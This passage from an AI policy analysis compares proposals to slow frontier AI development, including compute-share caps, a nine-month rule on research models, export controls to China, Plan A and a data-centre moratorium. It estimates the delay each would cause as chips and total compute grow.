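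A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A country would gain little from 100,000 hidden chips in a world full of data centres, but they could matter a great deal in a world without them, especially if the project had gained an order of magnitude or two from better algorithms over ten years. The proposer answered that chips probably break after about five years of use, so a secret project would run out of them unless it also had a secret chip factory.

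A milder version lets algorithms improve but heavily restricts the supply of compute. Its supporter guesses that in many scenarios this alone would cause a delay of 15 to 30 years. If hardware stays frozen, the formula behind the sixfold estimate can be used to calculate how severe the restriction would have to be. If the final period would otherwise take a year, adding 15 to 30 years would require cutting compute roughly 35- to 80-fold. A tenfold cut would add only five years. An earlier restriction could be milder, because it would also slow progress in the years before the final period.

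### Limits on the share of compute used for research

Plan A and the MIRI agreement both need an international deal. In August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about pacing AI development, the AI Futures Project proposed measures that the American government could take alone. The project's suggested split of compute, with 5 per cent for capabilities, does not limit growth in total compute.

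Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a simpler version. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share going to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

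A company's total compute can grow severalfold in a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025. Its computing power grew about fourfold a year because its hardware also became more efficient. Better chips therefore contributed a factor of about 1.33 a year (4 ÷ 3), and new capacity contributed a factor of three.

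The table below shows what a 15 per cent cap does if this fourfold growth continues. The company starts with 100 units of compute and, as in an example from Larsen and Dean, uses 64 per cent of them for capabilities research.

| Years after the cap begins | Total compute | Capabilities compute without the cap | Capabilities compute with a 15% cap | Share that would hold it at 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
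| 0 | 100 | 64 | 15 | 15% |
| 1 | 400 | 256 | 60 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,024 | 240 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 6,400 | 4,096 | 960 | 0.2% |

The cap cuts capabilities compute 4.3-fold at the start, and the company makes up the loss after 1.05 years. Under the catch-up rule, that is also the longest delay the cap can cause if it doesn't slow the growth of total compute. This is very close to Larsen and Dean's one-year estimate.

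A cap in absolute units would cause a longer delay. If capabilities compute were held at 15 units rather than 64, the example formula gives a slowdown factor of about 3, so a final period of one year would take three. Letting compute grow therefore halves the delay, from two years to one. The government could prevent that by lowering the share each year, but the share would soon have to be tiny. Even if the company built no new capacity and only replaced its chips, the share would have to fall from 15 to 11.3 per cent in the first year to cancel out the improvement in chips.

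If capacity and the share stayed the same, better chips alone would take five years to undo the cut. Chip progress is therefore only a modest part of the problem with a share limit. Most of the growth in compute comes from new data centres and more chips.

A share limit is also unlikely to slow chip progress much. Companies can still earn money from the compute they use for customers, so they have a reason to buy chips, and chip makers keep the income that pays for chip research. To add one unit of capabilities compute under a 15 per cent cap, a company has to buy almost seven units, compared with about 1.6 when it uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities. This makes capabilities research more expensive only if the company can't sell the rest at a profit.

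The simplest of the AI Futures Project's proposals sets the customer share at 100 per cent, which amounts to a temporary pause on training. Companies could prepare for the end of the pause by generating training data before it began, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. Their stock of chips would also keep growing. At OpenAI's recent pace, a company would have four times as much compute at the end of a one-year pause as at the start.

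Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, likewise prefer shifting resources over restricting hardware. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety and wider use of existing AI. They are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, and they think a political backlash might lead to broad, poorly reasoned bans on new data centres. A freeze on data centres would slow both customers and researchers, while their approach aims to avoid slowing customers.

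### Limits that don't mention compute

Another proposal from the AI Futures Project would let companies use AI for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule slows research more when AI is improving faster. When AI improves slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule has little effect. But nine months is most of an intelligence explosion that would otherwise take a year. In the group's modelling, progress is therefore faster at low capability levels than under its compute-share proposal, and slower at high ones.

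Better chips indirectly weaken the rule by letting a company run more copies of its old models, run more experiments, and train each new model on more compute. The extra compute would recover much of what the company lost by using older AI if research depends mainly on experiments, but little if it depends mainly on how clever the researchers are.

The group's preferred long-term policy is a ceiling on risk as estimated by outside assessors, for example a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Chip progress can make this kind of limit easier to meet. If companies agreed to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient, chips improving 1.4-fold a year would make up for the lost efficiency in 6.8 years, and fourfold annual growth in total compute would do so in 1.7 years. Plan A allows more hardware for the same reason. This reasoning holds only if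 the assessors can measure the risk and companies use the extra compute for safer methods.

### Export controls and the American lead

A limit in one country lasts only as long as its government can tolerate rivals catching up. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China by about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from copying American algorithms and training on the output of American models. It concludes that slowing down domestically can gain a year or so at most, while an international agreement could gain years or decades.

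Export controls are meant to lengthen that lead by denying one party better chips. Unlike all the limits above, they become stronger when chips improve faster. If a country can buy only chips of a fixed quality while everyone else's improve, its disadvantage grows at the rate of chip progress. Success is measured by how far the country trails its rival on the same date, so a control can succeed without delaying the first ASI.

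In 2024 CNAS projected that export controls would make training about ten times as expensive for Chinese developers by 2027 and leave them two to three years behind. The United States introduced its main controls in October 2022. For the disadvantage to reach tenfold in five years, the chips that China couldn't buy would have to improve about 1.6-fold a year relative to the ones it could. Performance per dollar grows a little more slowly, at 1.41- to 1.49-fold a year, which would produce a disadvantage of 5.6- to 7.3-fold over five years.

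The projected lag is consistent with the projected cost. Under the catch-up rule, a tenfold shortage of compute puts a developer about three years behind if compute grows 2.2-fold a year, and about two years behind if it grows 3.2-fold. At the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for OpenAI, the lag would be 1.7 years.

So far the lag appears to be much shorter than CNAS expected. The estimate of four to eight months is one group's judgement, and a lead in the best public models can differ from a lead in research. But DeepSeek-V3 also suggests that weaker chips don't necessarily cause a long lag, partly because chip controls don't stop software from spreading. A tenfold shortage in one country therefore causes a smaller delay than a tenfold cut everywhere.

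The policy also changed, which makes the projection hard to test. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. Any Chinese company that can buy newer chips no longer faces the growing disadvantage assumed in the projection. A short lag in 2026 therefore doesn't show how strict, lasting controls would have worked.

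China's own chip industry matters even under strict controls, since losing access to foreign chips gives China a stronger reason to develop its own. If it does, its disadvantage grows only to the extent that foreign chips improve faster than Chinese ones. For example, if foreign chips improved 1.4-fold a year and Chinese chips 1.2-fold, China would take 15 years to fall tenfold behind from an equal start. If both improved at the same rate, the disadvantage would stay constant.

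A longer timeline therefore helps the country with more capacity to build. In the discussion of Plan A, one participant argues that China can't win a race to ASI on the present schedule because it has too little compute and too little time to use its industrial strength. A ten-year delay would give it that time. Plan A also shares the gains deliberately. Before the deal, the United States has 80 per cent of the world's compute and China has 8 per cent. By 2040 the shares are 35 and 20 per cent, and according to the critique, China will also have reached the frontier in chip technology. If the deal broke down then, the United States would have lost most of its advantage in chips.

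### The proposals compared

The table below includes Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill to halt large new data centres. The fourth column gives the comparison that best suits each proposal's purpose.

| Proposal | What it limits | Unit | Baseline | What better chips do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | AI capability and software progress | Level of top human experts | No deal, with ASI in 2030 | Add to compute during the pause, and to the overhang if it fails |
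| Forethought's alternative | New compute and chip factories | New construction | Continued growth in compute | Nothing during the ban, then improve the first new chips after it |
| MIRI agreement | Training runs, unmonitored chips and research | FLOP and H100-equivalents | Continued growth in compute and software | Leave the ceilings alone but make violations cheaper |
| Dismantling the supply chain | Chip production | Factories and machines | Continued growth in compute | Little, because research and production mostly stop |
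| US share limits | Capabilities research | Percentage of a company's compute | Continued growth at the old share | Raise research compute along with the total |
| Nine-month rule | AI used for research | Months since training | Research with the newest AI | Allow more copies of older AI and more experiments |
| Data-centre moratorium | New large data centres | Megawatts | Continued construction | Raise compute in existing buildings, if owners may upgrade |
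| Export controls | One country's access to chips | Chip performance | The rival country on the same date | Widen the gap, unless the country's own chips keep pace |
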